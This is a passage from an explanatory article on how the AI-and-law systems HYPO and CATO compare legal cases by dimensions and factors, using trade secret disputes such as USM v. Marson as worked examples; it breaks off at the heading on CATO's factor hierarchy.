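# Comparing legal cases by factors and dimensions: HYPO, CATO and learned similarity

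## Why is it hard to say when two legal cases are alike?

Lawyers in England, the United States and other common law countries argue from past cases. A lawyer with an undecided case (the current case) looks for a decided case that came out the way her client would like, argues that the two are alike, and asks the court to decide the same way. In the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law began writing programs that could make such arguments. The two best known are HYPO, from the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, and its successor CATO, from the University of Pittsburgh. Both compared cases using a list of legally important features that experts had drawn up in advance. Many newer systems instead measure the similarity of two cases using numbers that a neural network derives from the text.

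Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, and deciding which ways count is an old problem in legal theory. Either kind of program needs some answer to it.

### Following and distinguishing

A precedent is a decided case that someone cites as a reason to decide the current case the same way. The doctrine that courts should stand by earlier decisions is called *stare decisis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of weight a past decision might carry. A court could treat it as good evidence of what the law is, since competent judges have already considered the question. Common law courts go further and treat the decision as part of the law itself, so it can bind later judges who think it was wrong. A lower court cannot depart from the ruling of a court above it, but an appeal court can usually overrule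 its own past decisions in some circumstances, after which they are no longer binding.

All of this applies only where the facts of the two cases are the "same". No two cases are the same in every respect, since they at least happened at different times or places. Theorists therefore speak of sameness in all *relevant* respects, which, according to the encyclopedia, raises the question of what makes a respect relevant. Rissland, Ashley and Branting, who built early systems of this kind, note the same gap in their short history, *Case-based reasoning and law* (2006). Judges must decide similar cases similarly, but *stare decisis* includes no method for determining similarity. The three researchers add that similarity can shift with one's viewpoint and desired outcome.

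A court that does not want to follow a precedent, and cannot overrule it, may still distinguish it by pointing to a difference between the cases. In the encyclopedia's example, a trustee wrongly hands over property held for the plaintiff (the party who sues), and the recipient, who paid nothing for it, has to give it back. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but she has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it because she relied on the gift to her own disadvantage. Formally, the new ruling has to keep every condition of the old one and add to them, and it must still produce the old result on the old facts. Within those limits the court is free, which is why so much legal argument concerns whether a particular difference matters.

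### The scaffold, the coffee urn and the car

Surface resemblance is a poor guide to whether two cases are alike. The standard illustration is a New York case about a Buick whose wheel, made of defective wood, crumbled, throwing the owner out. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with the manufacturer, and the court had to decide whether the manufacturer owed him a duty of care. Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, held that it did. He reasoned from a line of earlier cases that began with a seller who mislabeled a poison and later involved a painter's scaffold, a large coffee urn that exploded in a restaurant and bottles of aerated water. He also mentioned a lower court's ruling about an elevator, without approving or disapproving it.

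These things do not look like an automobile. *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon's survey of thirty years of work in the field, uses them to explain why HYPO's builders did not compare raw facts. In his summary, the things were linked because all were dangerous, but not visibly so.

That is a handy gloss, though Cardozo's own test was a bit different. He asked whether a thing was "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril when negligently made", and whether the maker knew that people other than the buyer would use it without testing it again. The part about testing helps with a case that a search for resemblance would get wrong. Some years before the urn, a steam boiler had exploded, and a New York court had let its manufacturer off. An exploding boiler looks like about as close a match for an exploding steam-driven urn as anyone could hope to find. But the buyer of the boiler had tested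 it himself, and the manufacturer had known that its own test would not be the last one. (Cardozo was not fond of the decision. He noted that commentators had criticised it and confined it to its special facts.)

The dissenting judge, Willard Bartlett, made a more obvious comparison, to a horse-drawn carriage. The car had been moving at eight miles an hour, and he wrote that a bad wheel at that speed was no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage, whose maker owed no duty to strangers. On the surface this was the better match, since a car and a carriage both have wheels, seats and passengers. Cardozo answered that the car was designed to go fifty miles an hour, and that precedents from the days of the stagecoach did not fit the travel of 1916. The two judges agreed about what had happened to the wheel but disagreed about which features of the case should matter in law.

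The relevant respect also changes with the legal question. When the question is whether a manufacturer owes a duty to strangers, the elevator is grouped with the urn. But a California case of the same period asked how much care an elevator's owner owes to the people riding in it, and the court applied the rules for common carriers, businesses such as railways that transport the public. Schauer and Spellman, in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, use the California case to set out a sceptical argument about legal analogy. A green hat resembles a green truck in being green, so, the argument goes, a judge learns nothing from likeness alone. Suppose a shopper falls ill from a tin of contaminated artichokes and wants to rely on the Buick case against the canner. She has to ask whether carelessness in canning could be expected to cause danger, rather than whether artichokes are similar to cars,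 and to ask that she must already have the rule. According to the sceptics, the rule decides the case, and "analogy" is a name that judges give to the result.

It is also hard to decide how broadly to state the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the British counterpart of the Buick case, in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The bottle could be relevant as a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, or anything that can injure people if made carelessly. Each description is true, but each makes the decision a precedent for a different range of later cases. The court's reasoning often supports one level of generality, but not always clearly.

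Schauer and Spellman agree with the sceptics that some principle has to connect the two cases, but psychological research indicates that people who draw analogies go directly from one particular to another without consciously retrieving that principle. Training changes which analogies they draw. A specialist in American free speech law sees at once that a Nazi march resembles a civil rights demonstration of the 1960s because officials tried to keep both groups off the streets for their views. Most other people would find the comparison bizarre or offensive.

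If this is right, it is hard to program a computer to do the same. Lawyers know which similarities matter, but they rely partly on habits that they do not normally spell out.

### Trade secret law in outline

HYPO and CATO both dealt with American trade secret law, which applies when a business complains that someone has taken its confidential know-how. The plaintiff must prove that there was a secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. The defendant is often a competitor that hired away one of the plaintiff's employees or saw the information during negotiations. HYPO's builders started from court decisions and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (First) of Torts* (1939), an influential summary of American case law by a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics.

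The current federal definition of a trade secret, published on GovInfo, has two main requirements. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. An owner can tell the employees who use a process, or outsiders who promise to keep quiet, without losing protection. The Restatement's drafters thought an exact definition was impossible, according to their commentary (reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller), and they listed six considerations instead. The first three are how widely people outside the business know the information, how many people inside the business know it, and how far the owner went to guard it. Rothman (2025), in *The Curious Persistence of the Six-Factor Trade Secret Test*, describes how courts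 have kept using the six considerations long after newer definitions became available.

Misappropriation can happen in four ways under the Restatement. A person who discloses or uses someone else's secret without a privilege to do so is liable if:

- he discovered it by improper means;
- he betrayed a confidence that the owner had placed in him;
- he got it from a third person, knowing that it was a secret and that this person had obtained it improperly or had no right to pass it on;
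- he knew that it was a secret and that he had received it by mistake.

Under the U.S. Code (2021), improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one.

A trade secret, unlike a patent, gives its owner no monopoly over the information, and the usual defences follow from this. According to a later commentary in the database of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the owner's right held only against people who had acquired or used the information improperly. A competitor is safe if he worked out the same process independently or reverse engineered it, meaning that he examined a product and worked out how it was made or how it functions. All state trade secret laws allow reverse engineering, according to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook for practitioners.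 A defendant can also argue that the information was available from legitimate sources, or that the plaintiff never protected it properly.

The last of these was the main issue in *USM Corp. v. Marson Fastener Corp* (1979), a dispute about the manufacture of blind rivets that went to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court. HYPO's developers later used the case as a worked example. A lower-court judge had dismissed USM's complaint. USM argued on appeal that it had done enough to keep its secret, and the higher court ruled that the dismissal was wrong. No fixed quantity of locks, badges and signed agreements counts as reasonable, so a lawyer on either side has to compare USM's precautions with those in earlier cases. The field is good for testing a program that argues from precedent because the main considerations are well known, but their relative weight is open to argument in almost every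 case.

### Two ways to compute likeness

One way to build such a program is to have experts write down the relevant features. HYPO's features were dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects of a case whose values usually run from most favourable to the plaintiff to most favourable to the defendant. One dimension was the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. The plaintiff's claim is strongest when there are none and gets weaker as the number grows. CATO instead used factors, which are stereotypical fact patterns that are either present in a case or absent, and that always favour the same side. "The plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders" is a factor for the defendant, and "the defendant bribed an employee" is one for the plaintiff. With either system, a person reads each case and records its features or the facts behind them, and the program then reasons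 about which features two cases share and which they do not.

The other way is to let a neural network do the describing. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them, by which a network represents a text. Training adjusts the network so that texts which its designers want to count as similar end up with similar lists. To compare two texts, a program commonly takes the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space. For embeddings *a* and *b*,

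cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where the top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. With two-number lists for simplicity, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Nobody has to decide in advance what matters, and the score comes with no statement of what did.

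Researchers in the 1980s had both principled and practical reasons for choosing the expert's list. Statistical methods that could in theory have separated plaintiffs' wins from defendants' wins already existed, but Bench-Capon gives two reasons why they did not suit HYPO. HYPO was meant to model how lawyers reason, and lawyers do not reason that way. More importantly, such methods would have needed hundreds or even thousands of analysed cases, and HYPO had 33. Cases are now much less scarce, at least for systems that work on plain text, so the choice is open again.

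When a program compares cases using an explicit list of relevant features, a lawyer can see which feature it matched two cases on and dispute it. But someone has to compile the list and apply it to every case, and the comparison cannot account for any consideration missing from the list.

### A short chronology

Rissland and colleagues and Bench-Capon trace the early history.

- 1984: Edwina Rissland, who had studied how mathematicians and lawyers use invented examples, introduces dimensions in a paper with co-authors. The first use for them was to generate hypotheticals, made-up cases that alter a real one, for instance to make it more extreme. HYPO takes its name from these.
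- 1987 to 1990: Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley present HYPO at the first International Conference on AI and Law. Ashley completes his dissertation on it in 1988 and publishes it as a book in 1990.
- 1990s: Ashley, by now in Pittsburgh, builds CATO with his student Vincent Aleven to teach law students how to argue with cases. Aleven's dissertation follows in 1997.
- 2003 to 2009: Ashley and another student, Stefanie Brüninghaus, use factors to predict who will win a case, and link the predictor to a program that looks for the factors in written descriptions of cases.
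- From 2023: researchers turn to large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text to produce text of their own, both to pick out the features of a case and to compare one case with another.

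## How did HYPO compare cases and argue from them?

A lawyer using HYPO entered the facts of an undecided trade secret dispute, and the program printed an outline of the arguments each side could make from decided cases. In *Compare and Contrast*, Ashley and Rissland (1987) describe five steps in this process. HYPO first identified which of its dimensions applied to the current case. It then arranged the precedents by the dimensions they shared with that case, selected the closest for each side, and put together arguments, replies and rebuttals. Finally, it suggested changes to the facts that would strengthen or weaken one side's position.

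Ashley's doctoral dissertation, *Modelling Legal Argument* (1988), gives the fullest account of HYPO and reproduces its output for four disputes, including the blind rivet case, *USM v. Marson*.

### From facts to dimensions

From 1954 to 1959, USM developed a machine to make blind rivets, fasteners that a worker can insert from one side only. Marson hired a USM employee to build a similar machine and gave him blueprints of USM's. USM had made its employees sign nondisclosure agreements and had kept the public out of its production areas. But it had not stamped the drawings "confidential" or told employees that the drawings were secret, and it had let distributors, including Marson, tour the plant under escort.

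The person entering the case filled in frames, which work like forms with labelled blanks. There was one frame for each party, one for each product and one for the secret information. The frame for USM's machine gave a development time of 60 months, and the frame for Marson's gave 36. The frame for USM's machine also listed four security measures: minimal measures, controlled access to the premises, restrictions on visitors and employee nondisclosure agreements. The number of outsiders who had learned the secret was left blank, as were the lists of employees.

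The program then tested the frames against simple conditions, which Ashley calls factual predicates, such as whether there is a corporate plaintiff or whether anyone disclosed the information. A dimension applies only if the case satisfies all its conditions. For the security dimension, the plaintiff must be a company that makes a product, there must be development information about that product, the defendant must be a company with a competing product, and the frames must contain something about precautions. Each dimension also specifies which blank to look at when comparing two cases, and which direction of change helps the plaintiff.

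When a case satisfied some but not all of a dimension's conditions, HYPO listed that dimension as a near miss. It did not use near misses in the basic comparison of cases, but it used them later to invent hypotheticals.

Two dimensions applied to USM's case, one for security measures and one for the competitive advantage Marson had gained. HYPO used none of the other facts in the comparison. The master, a fact-finder appointed by the court, had found that Marson acquired the blueprints improperly. A lawyer would probably want to mention this finding, but HYPO had no dimension for it. The hired employee had no effect either, because the employee lists were empty.

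### Thirteen dimensions of different kinds

HYPO had 13 dimensions, but Bench-Capon reviews them all and finds that few are smooth scales. The table follows his classification.

| Dimension | Which facts help which side | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage gained | Access to the information saved the defendant time or money (p) | Continuous |
| Vertical knowledge | The information concerns customers' business, not technology (d) | Two |
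| Secrets voluntarily disclosed | The plaintiff told more outsiders (d) | A count |
| Disclosures subject to restriction | The outsiders agreed to keep the secret (p) | A percentage, but only 0 and 100 occur |
| Agreement supported by consideration | The defendant received something of value for the agreement (p) | Two |
| Common employee paid to change employers | The defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to switch (p) | In effect one |
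| Noncompetition agreement | The plaintiff's former employee had signed one (p) | Two |
| Common employee transferred product tools | The employee brought tools or product information along (p) | One |
| Nondisclosure agreement with the defendant | The defendant had signed one (p) | Two |
| Common employee sole developer | The employee who left had developed the product alone (d) | Two, perhaps one |
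| Nondisclosure agreement specific | The agreement refers to the product in question (p) | Two |
| Disclosure in negotiations | The plaintiff told the defendant during negotiations (d) | Two |
| Security measures adopted | The plaintiff took more precautions (p) | Eight points, from minimal measures to employee nondisclosure agreements |

A dimension with one value applies only when a certain fact is present, but in a dimension with two values, the absence of the fact helps the other side. If the defendant paid an employee to change jobs, that is a strong point for the plaintiff. If nobody was paid, the dimension does not apply, and the defendant gains nothing. The dimension for consideration, the lawyers' term for whatever a party gets in return for a promise, has two values. A defendant who received something has a promise to keep, and one who received nothing can argue that the promise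 does not bind him. In one of the printouts that Ashley reproduces, HYPO makes the second argument from an old New York contract case, *Dougherty v. Salt*.

Even the continuous dimensions are somewhat rough. The competitive advantage dimension combines savings in time with savings in money, and Bench-Capon finds it unclear how the two are combined. He suggests that two separate dimensions might have been more convenient.

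How the program compared two cases therefore depended on the dimension, and Ashley provided five kinds of comparison. The program could check whether a case had any of something, whether one list contained every item in another plus others, which of two values came later in a fixed order, or which of two numbers was larger, or it could run a computation.

A case can be weak on several dimensions and still succeed, because none of them was meant as part of a definition of a trade secret. Ashley admitted a dimension if at least one court had decided a case because of the feature it described or in spite of it, so a lawyer who relied on that feature would always have a case to cite.

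### The claims lattice

HYPO had a small library of precedents. Ashley counts 30 in the dissertation, and Bench-Capon's figure of 33 comes from the 1990 book version. For each new case, HYPO retrieved every precedent that shared at least one dimension with it and arranged them in a claims lattice.

The ordering rule uses only set inclusion. For a precedent *p*, let *S*(*p*) be the set of dimensions that apply to both *p* and the current case. A precedent *p* is more on-point than *q* if *S*(*p*) contains every dimension in *S*(*q*) and at least one other. If the two sets are identical, the precedents are equally on-point. If each set contains a dimension that the other lacks, the rule doesn't rank one precedent above the other.

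Suppose dimensions 1 to 5 apply to the current case. Precedent A shares {1, 2, 3}, precedent B shares {1, 2}, and precedent C shares {4, 5}. The lattice looks like this:

```
        current case {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
            /                \
      A {1, 2, 3}          C {4, 5}
           |
       B {1, 2}
```

A is more on-point than B. C is on a separate branch, so it ranks neither above nor below A or B. A and C are both "most on-point" because no case in the library is more on-point than either.

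The rule ignores dimensions that apply to the precedent but not to the current case, so a precedent with {1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 10} would sit right beside A. (HYPO uses the extra dimensions later, to distinguish the precedent.) The rule also ignores position on a dimension, so a plaintiff who told two outsiders and one who told two thousand share the disclosure dimension equally. A shared dimension counts whichever side it favours. This makes sense because a plaintiff is glad to cite a case with the same weakness as her own if the plaintiff in that case won anyway.

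USM's case had only two dimensions, so its lattice was simple. One precedent, *Space Aero v. Darling*, shared both. Five shared only the security dimension. Plaintiffs had won three of these (*Eastern Marble*, *Peggy Lawton* and *Plant Industries*) and defendants two (*Healy* and *Amoco*). Another six shared only competitive advantage, including *Telex v. IBM*, which the plaintiff won, and *Pressure Science v. Kramer*, which the defendant won. The lattice excluded the library's other cases, which shared neither dimension.

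### Why leave some precedents unranked?

HYPO did not rank precedents by the number of shared dimensions, because that would assume that every dimension matters equally. In the small lattice above, such a ranking would put A first with three, and B and C would tie with two each. But if dimensions 4 and 5 concern a secret that the plaintiff gave away freely, a defendant's lawyer is unlikely to agree that C is less relevant than A because it has one fewer dimension.

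The problem remains if each dimension has a positive weight and a precedent's score is the sum of the weights of the dimensions it shares. A beats B whatever the weights are, because it shares every dimension that B does and dimension 3 as well. Whether A beats C depends on the weights. If every dimension has a weight of 1, A wins by 3 to 2, but if dimensions 4 and 5 are raised to a weight of 2, C wins by 4 to 3. Whenever neither precedent's set of shared dimensions includes the other's, some weights put the first precedent ahead and others put the second ahead. HYPO's ordering keeps exactly those rankings that hold under every choice of positive weights.

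In *Waiting on Weighting* (1988), Ashley and Rissland describe this as a "least commitment" scheme, a deliberate policy of putting off any assignment of weights for as long as possible. Roth's thesis comparing HYPO with later models, *Case-based reasoning in the law* (2003), quotes Ashley's reason from the 1990 book, which is that the law has "no weighting scheme or function" that yields the right answer by deduction or mathematics. A similarity score, whether a weighted sum or a cosine similarity, gives each precedent a single number. It therefore ranks or ties every pair of precedents, including pairs that lawyers would want to argue about.

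A gap in the ranking can show that both sides have a strong argument, as in one of Ashley's real examples, *Structural Dynamics*. The dispute was over a computer program whose developers had gone to work for a competitor after signing a nondisclosure agreement. The plaintiff could cite *Analogic*, which shared the agreement and the fact that a former employee had brought product information to the defendant. The defendant could cite *Amoco*, which shared the agreement and the fact that the departing employee had been the sole developer. Neither set of similarities includes the other, so neither case ranks above the other. HYPO reported that both sides could make a strong argument, which seems about right. The plaintiff might also have cited *Telex*, but it shared only the agreement, so *Amoco* was strictly more on-point and HYPO produced it as a counterexample.

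The drawback of this approach was that HYPO did not determine who should win. It printed a summary of the balance, which rated one side's argument as stronger if only that side had precedents that no opposing case could outrank, as happened for USM. But Roth points out that nothing in the program determines whether a conclusion follows from the cases cited for it. Predicting an outcome required a further rule, which researchers later added.

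One could also learn from the precedents where the boundary lies between plaintiffs' wins and defendants' wins. Bench-Capon illustrates this with a simpler example, the law on when American police may search something without a warrant. It has roughly two dimensions, how urgent the search is and how much privacy the owner can expect. Each decided case becomes a point on a flat map, and the task is to draw a boundary between the searches that needed a warrant and those that did not. The principle is the same with 13 dimensions.

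The map makes Bench-Capon's two objections to doing this in HYPO look stronger. He objects that lawyers do not reason this way and that there were too few cases. A lawyer can argue from one or two points without drawing a boundary. If the new search was more urgent than one that a court allowed without a warrant, and the owner had less privacy to lose, the old case is a strong argument for allowing the new one. If the search was more urgent but also more intrusive, both sides can argue from the old case. HYPO also had only some thirty cases, most of which used no more than four or five of the 13 dimensions, so the space was very large and mostly empty. An expert would have had to analyse every further case by hand, which Bench-Capon considers too much to ask of a doctoral project in the 1980s.

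### Three plies in the rivet case

HYPO's arguments had three turns, or plies. One side cited a precedent and pointed out its similarities to the current case. The other side distinguished that precedent and cited any counterexamples it had. The first side then answered the counterexamples.

For USM, the obvious precedent was *Space Aero*. In the first ply, HYPO listed the two dimensions the cases shared: the plaintiff had adopted security measures, and access to its information had saved the defendant time or expense. In the second ply, HYPO distinguished the case on Marson's behalf. The defendant in *Space Aero* had paid the plaintiff's former employee to change jobs, and that employee had brought product information with him. According to the frames, neither had happened in USM's case. No other precedent shared both dimensions, so there was no counterexample and HYPO printed "None" for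 the rebuttal.

Both distinctions come from dimensions that apply to the precedent and not to the current case. Marson can use them because each gave the plaintiff in *Space Aero* a stronger case than USM has. A fact that made USM's case stronger would not help Marson, since it would give the court even more reason to decide for USM. A defendant can also draw this kind of distinction when the current plaintiff's case has a weakness that the precedent lacked.

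These distinctions were only as reliable as the case data entered into HYPO. Ashley's own summary of the dispute mentions that Marson hired a USM employee. If the frames had included that employee and the terms on which he moved, the distinction about paying an employee to switch might have disappeared, or even become another similarity.

The first complete exchange is one level down in the lattice, among the precedents that shared only the security dimension. For USM, HYPO cited *Eastern Marble*, in which a Massachusetts plaintiff with security measures had won. In the response for Marson, it distinguished *Eastern Marble* because the parties there had a nondisclosure agreement with each other, which USM and Marson did not. It also cited a counterexample, *Healy v. Murphy*, another Massachusetts case, which the defendant had won. *Healy* was equally on-point because it shared the same single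 dimension. In the rebuttal for USM, HYPO distinguished *Healy* because USM had adopted more security measures than the plaintiff in that case, and Marson had saved more time or expense than the defendant.

The first ground is a different kind of distinction, because both cases have the security measures dimension but lie at different points on it. HYPO could also use this technique for Marson. When it cited *Telex* for USM because of the competitive advantage that the defendant had gained, it replied for Marson that the defendant in *Telex* had saved more than Marson did. HYPO could not have produced that reply if it had recorded only whether there was an advantage.

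The real court also relied on *Eastern Marble* and distinguished *Healy*, holding that the owner of a secret need not take "heroic measures" to protect it. In this exchange, then, HYPO used the same two precedents for the same purposes as the judges did. The match is encouraging but a weak test, because only five precedents in the library shared just the security dimension with USM's case, and Ashley had put both of the court's choices among them.

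HYPO found no reply for Marson to two other precedents, *Plant Industries* and *Peggy Lawton*. (USM's lawyers could not have cited *Peggy Lawton*, which was decided in 1984, five years after USM's case, but HYPO did not check for this.) A precedent that the opponent cannot distinguish is especially valuable because, as Roth explains, the current case is then at least as strong for the side that won the precedent as the precedent itself was. This makes the current case an *a fortiori* case. When two precedents for the same side were equally on-point and the opponent could distinguish only one, HYPO treated the other as the stronger citation.

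A lawyer could also choose a precedent herself and see how HYPO would respond. When Ashley selected *Healy* for Marson, the program distinguished it on the two grounds already given and cited three cases against it. *Plant Industries* and *Peggy Lawton* were as on-point as *Healy*, and *Space Aero* was more on-point because it also shared the competitive advantage.

### When is a weakness fatal?

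A plaintiff who distinguishes an unfavourable precedent still has to show that she can win despite the weakness in her case. For that she needs a precedent in which another plaintiff won despite being at least as badly off in the same respect. Ashley and Rissland give an example loosely based on the dispute between Crown Industries and Kawneer.

Crown had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic door openers and accused Kawneer of copying its secrets. Five public shops were already using the power packs, and Crown had discussed them with a third party and with Kawneer. In HYPO's analysis, only one dimension applied, the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. The program argued for Kawneer by citing *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam*, in which the plaintiff had disclosed its secrets to outsiders and lost.

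Replying for Crown, HYPO first distinguished *Midland-Ross* by degree, since that plaintiff had made disclosures to 100 outsiders and Crown to only a handful. (The paper gives Crown's number as five in one place and seven in another.) It then cited *Data General*, whose plaintiff had made disclosures to 6,000 outsiders and still won, to argue that Crown's few disclosures need not defeat its claim.

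Crown's case, with about five disclosures, is undecided. The defendant won the case with 100 disclosures, and the plaintiff won the one with 6,000. If only the number of disclosures mattered, those two results would be the wrong way round. As Bench-Capon describes the logic of the move, when both sides have won cases within a stretch of a dimension, some other dimension is probably deciding them. Ashley calls a precedent such as *Data General* a boundary counterexample, meaning a case that lies far towards one side's end of a dimension but that the other side won.

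Kawneer's rebuttal relied on the other dimension. The 6,000 outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, and the outsiders in Crown's case had not. This seems a good answer, and it makes *Data General* weak support for Crown on the facts as they stood. The court that decided the real dispute ruled against Crown and cited *Midland-Ross*, which HYPO had also cited. Ashley and Rissland present this as agreement between the program and the judge, but HYPO had only two cases to choose from as the defendant's best, not counting the Crown decision itself.

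### Changing the facts

*Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?* (Bench-Capon, 2023) quotes an early paper in which Rissland wrote that hypotheticals help to explore legal doctrines and uncover students' assumptions. A practising lawyer has a more immediate use for them, because the facts may look different by the trial and she wants to know which changes would hurt her case.

HYPO made hypotheticals in two main ways. It could move a case along a dimension that already applied, for instance by raising the number of Crown's disclosures from five to 100 or 6,000. Bench-Capon explains that when a current case lies between precedents with different outcomes, shifting it step by step lets people consult their intuitions about where the line should fall. HYPO could also make a near-miss dimension apply by supplying the missing fact.

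Crown's case had such a near miss. HYPO's dimension for disclosures subject to restriction failed to apply only because nobody had promised Crown confidentiality. If someone had, *Data General* would share two dimensions with the case, disclosure and restriction, while *Midland-Ross* would still share only disclosure. *Data General* would then be strictly more on-point, and Crown could cite it to outrank *Midland-Ross*, the precedent Kawneer relied on. Kawneer would also lose its best rebuttal, which depended on a difference in confidentiality. HYPO could compare the lattices before and after adding this one fact and detect that it reversed the balance of the argument.

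To choose hypotheticals, HYPO searched for a precedent that would help one side if some further fact were true, and then proposed that fact. For *Structural Dynamics*, one hypothetical was that the plaintiff had adopted security measures, with *Eastern Marble* as the case to compare. For USM, HYPO printed three hypotheticals, all favouring Marson. In the first, USM had disclosed its information both to outsiders and to Marson during negotiations, and the case to compare was *Crown*. In the second, it had made disclosures only in negotiations, as in *Speedry*. The third combined such disclosures with information about customers' business, as in *Automated Systems v. Service Bureau*.

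USM's lawyers had reason to worry about disclosure to outsiders because of the escorted tours. Such disclosure also explains a discrepancy between two accounts of the case. Bench-Capon distinguishes *Space Aero* by USM's disclosures to outsiders, then cites *Automated Systems* and *Crown* as counterexamples. In the output that Ashley reproduces, the distinctions are the two about the employee, and *Automated Systems* and *Crown* appear only among the hypotheticals. Bench-Capon took his lattice from the 1990 book, and it probably included near-miss dimensions as well as those that applied. His version is better read as an argument about a slightly different case, in which USM had disclosed its secret to outsiders.

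If USM really had disclosed its secret to outsiders, and to Marson during their negotiations, USM could still cite *Space Aero*, which shares security measures and competitive advantage. Marson could distinguish *Space Aero* because the plaintiff there had made no such disclosures, and could cite *Crown*, which shares both kinds of disclosure and which the defendant won. Bench-Capon calls *Crown* "as on point" as *Space Aero*. Under the inclusion rule the two cases are unranked, because they share different dimensions with the current case, but the effect is similar because neither outranks the other. *Automated Systems* would be in the same position if the information had also concerned customers, though that is less plausible because USM's secret was a machine.

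USM can distinguish *Crown* in the rebuttal because USM had security measures and Marson had saved development time, and neither dimension applies to *Crown* in HYPO's library. USM can also cite *Data General* to show that telling outsiders the secret does not necessarily defeat a claim. Marson would no doubt reply that the outsiders in *Data General* had promised to keep the secret, but that would be a fourth ply, and HYPO stopped at three.

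## How did CATO decide which differences matter?

HYPO could list the differences between two cases but could not argue about how much they mattered. When it distinguished *Space Aero* because the defendant there had paid an employee to change jobs, it could not reply on USM's behalf that Marson had obtained the blueprints by equally bad means. Lawyers routinely make this kind of reply, and CATO could make it too.

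CATO was designed to teach law students to distinguish cases. According to Bench-Capon, it was supposed to show them which differences they can use, which of those an opponent can explain away, and how. Aleven (2003), in *Using background knowledge in case-based legal reasoning*, argues that earlier programs lacked the "middle-level" knowledge that attorneys use for this, which is knowledge of why a fact matters in law. For example, a lawyer knows that a locked laboratory and a signed nondisclosure agreement both protect a secret, but HYPO had a separate dimension for each and nothing that connected them.

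Students worked with a database of cases and could ask CATO for sample arguments about them. The program gave students good and bad examples of distinguishing and explained what was wrong with the bad ones. Aleven's *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation* reports that their tasks included written arguments and an exercise in induction, or drawing a general lesson from particular cases.

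### Twenty-six factors

CATO described each case by a list of factors. A person read the case and decided which factors were present, so the program, unlike HYPO, never handled the underlying facts. CATO's library held 148 cases, more than four times as many as HYPO's.

CATO used 26 factors, 13 for each side, numbered F1 to F27 with no F9. The meanings in this table follow the lists in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) and *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025).

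| Factors for the plaintiff (p) | Factors for the defendant (d) |
|---|---|
| F2: The defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to switch jobs | F1: The plaintiff disclosed the information to the defendant in negotiations |
| F4: The defendant agreed not to disclose the information | F3: The employee being sued developed the product alone |
| F6: The plaintiff took security measures | F5: The nondisclosure agreement did not specify what was confidential |
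| F7: A former employee brought the plaintiff's development information along | F10: The plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders |
| F8: Access to the information saved the defendant time or expense | F11: The information concerns customers and suppliers |
| F12: The outsiders who received the information were under confidentiality restrictions | F16: Others could learn the information by reverse engineering |
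| F13: The parties had a noncompetition agreement | F17: The defendant developed its product independently |
| F14: The defendant used materials under confidentiality restrictions | F19: The plaintiff took no security measures |
| F15: The plaintiff was the only maker of the product | F20: Competitors knew the information |
| F18: The two products were identical | F23: The plaintiff agreed to waive confidentiality |
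| F21: The defendant knew that the information was confidential | F24: The information was available from public sources |
| F22: The defendant used invasive techniques to get the information | F25: The defendant did reverse engineer the information |
| F26: The defendant got the information by deception | F27: The plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum |

Twelve of HYPO's 13 dimensions correspond to one or more of these factors. The exception is the dimension for consideration, which belongs to contract law. Most of the factors without a counterpart in HYPO concern how the defendant got the information, honestly or not. CATO could probably have represented a finding like the master's in USM's case, that the defendant acquired blueprints improperly.

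The absence of a factor does not usually help the other side. Security is the one exception, and *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) notes that CATO handles it with two factors, F6 if the plaintiff took security measures and F19 if she took none. A case can have neither factor. If the plaintiff locked the door but did little else, her precautions may be too slight to count in her favour under F6, but F19 would be false because she took some.

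### Which differences can a lawyer use?

Differences between cases in this form are easy to find. Suppose the plaintiff cites a precedent that an earlier plaintiff won. The factors in the two cases fall into six groups, according to which side a factor favours and whether it appears in both cases, only in the current case or only in the precedent.

| | In both cases | Only in the current case | Only in the precedent |
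|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's factors | Similarity | Current plaintiff is stronger | **Current plaintiff is weaker** |
| Defendant's factors | Similarity | **Current plaintiff is weaker** | Current plaintiff is stronger |

The defendant can use only the two groups in bold. As in HYPO, a difference that strengthens the current plaintiff's case does not help the defendant.

A defendant's factor found only in the precedent is a difference of this kind, because it means that the earlier plaintiff won despite a handicap that the current plaintiff does not have. (The text of Bench-Capon's survey swaps two of the groups here. It counts defendant's factors found only in the precedent among the usable distinctions and leaves out those found only in the current case. The account by Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Towards Formalising Argumentation about Legal Cases*, has them the right way round.)

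The same rule works for either side. Let *P* be the set of factors in the precedent and *C* the set in the current case. A factor is a distinction if

- it is in *P* but not in *C*, and favours the side that won the precedent; or
- it is in *C* but not in *P*, and favours the side that lost the precedent.

If no factor meets either condition, the current case is an *a fortiori* case. Otherwise, the parties can argue about whether the distinctions matter. CATO needed its other main component for these arguments.

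### The factor hierarchy

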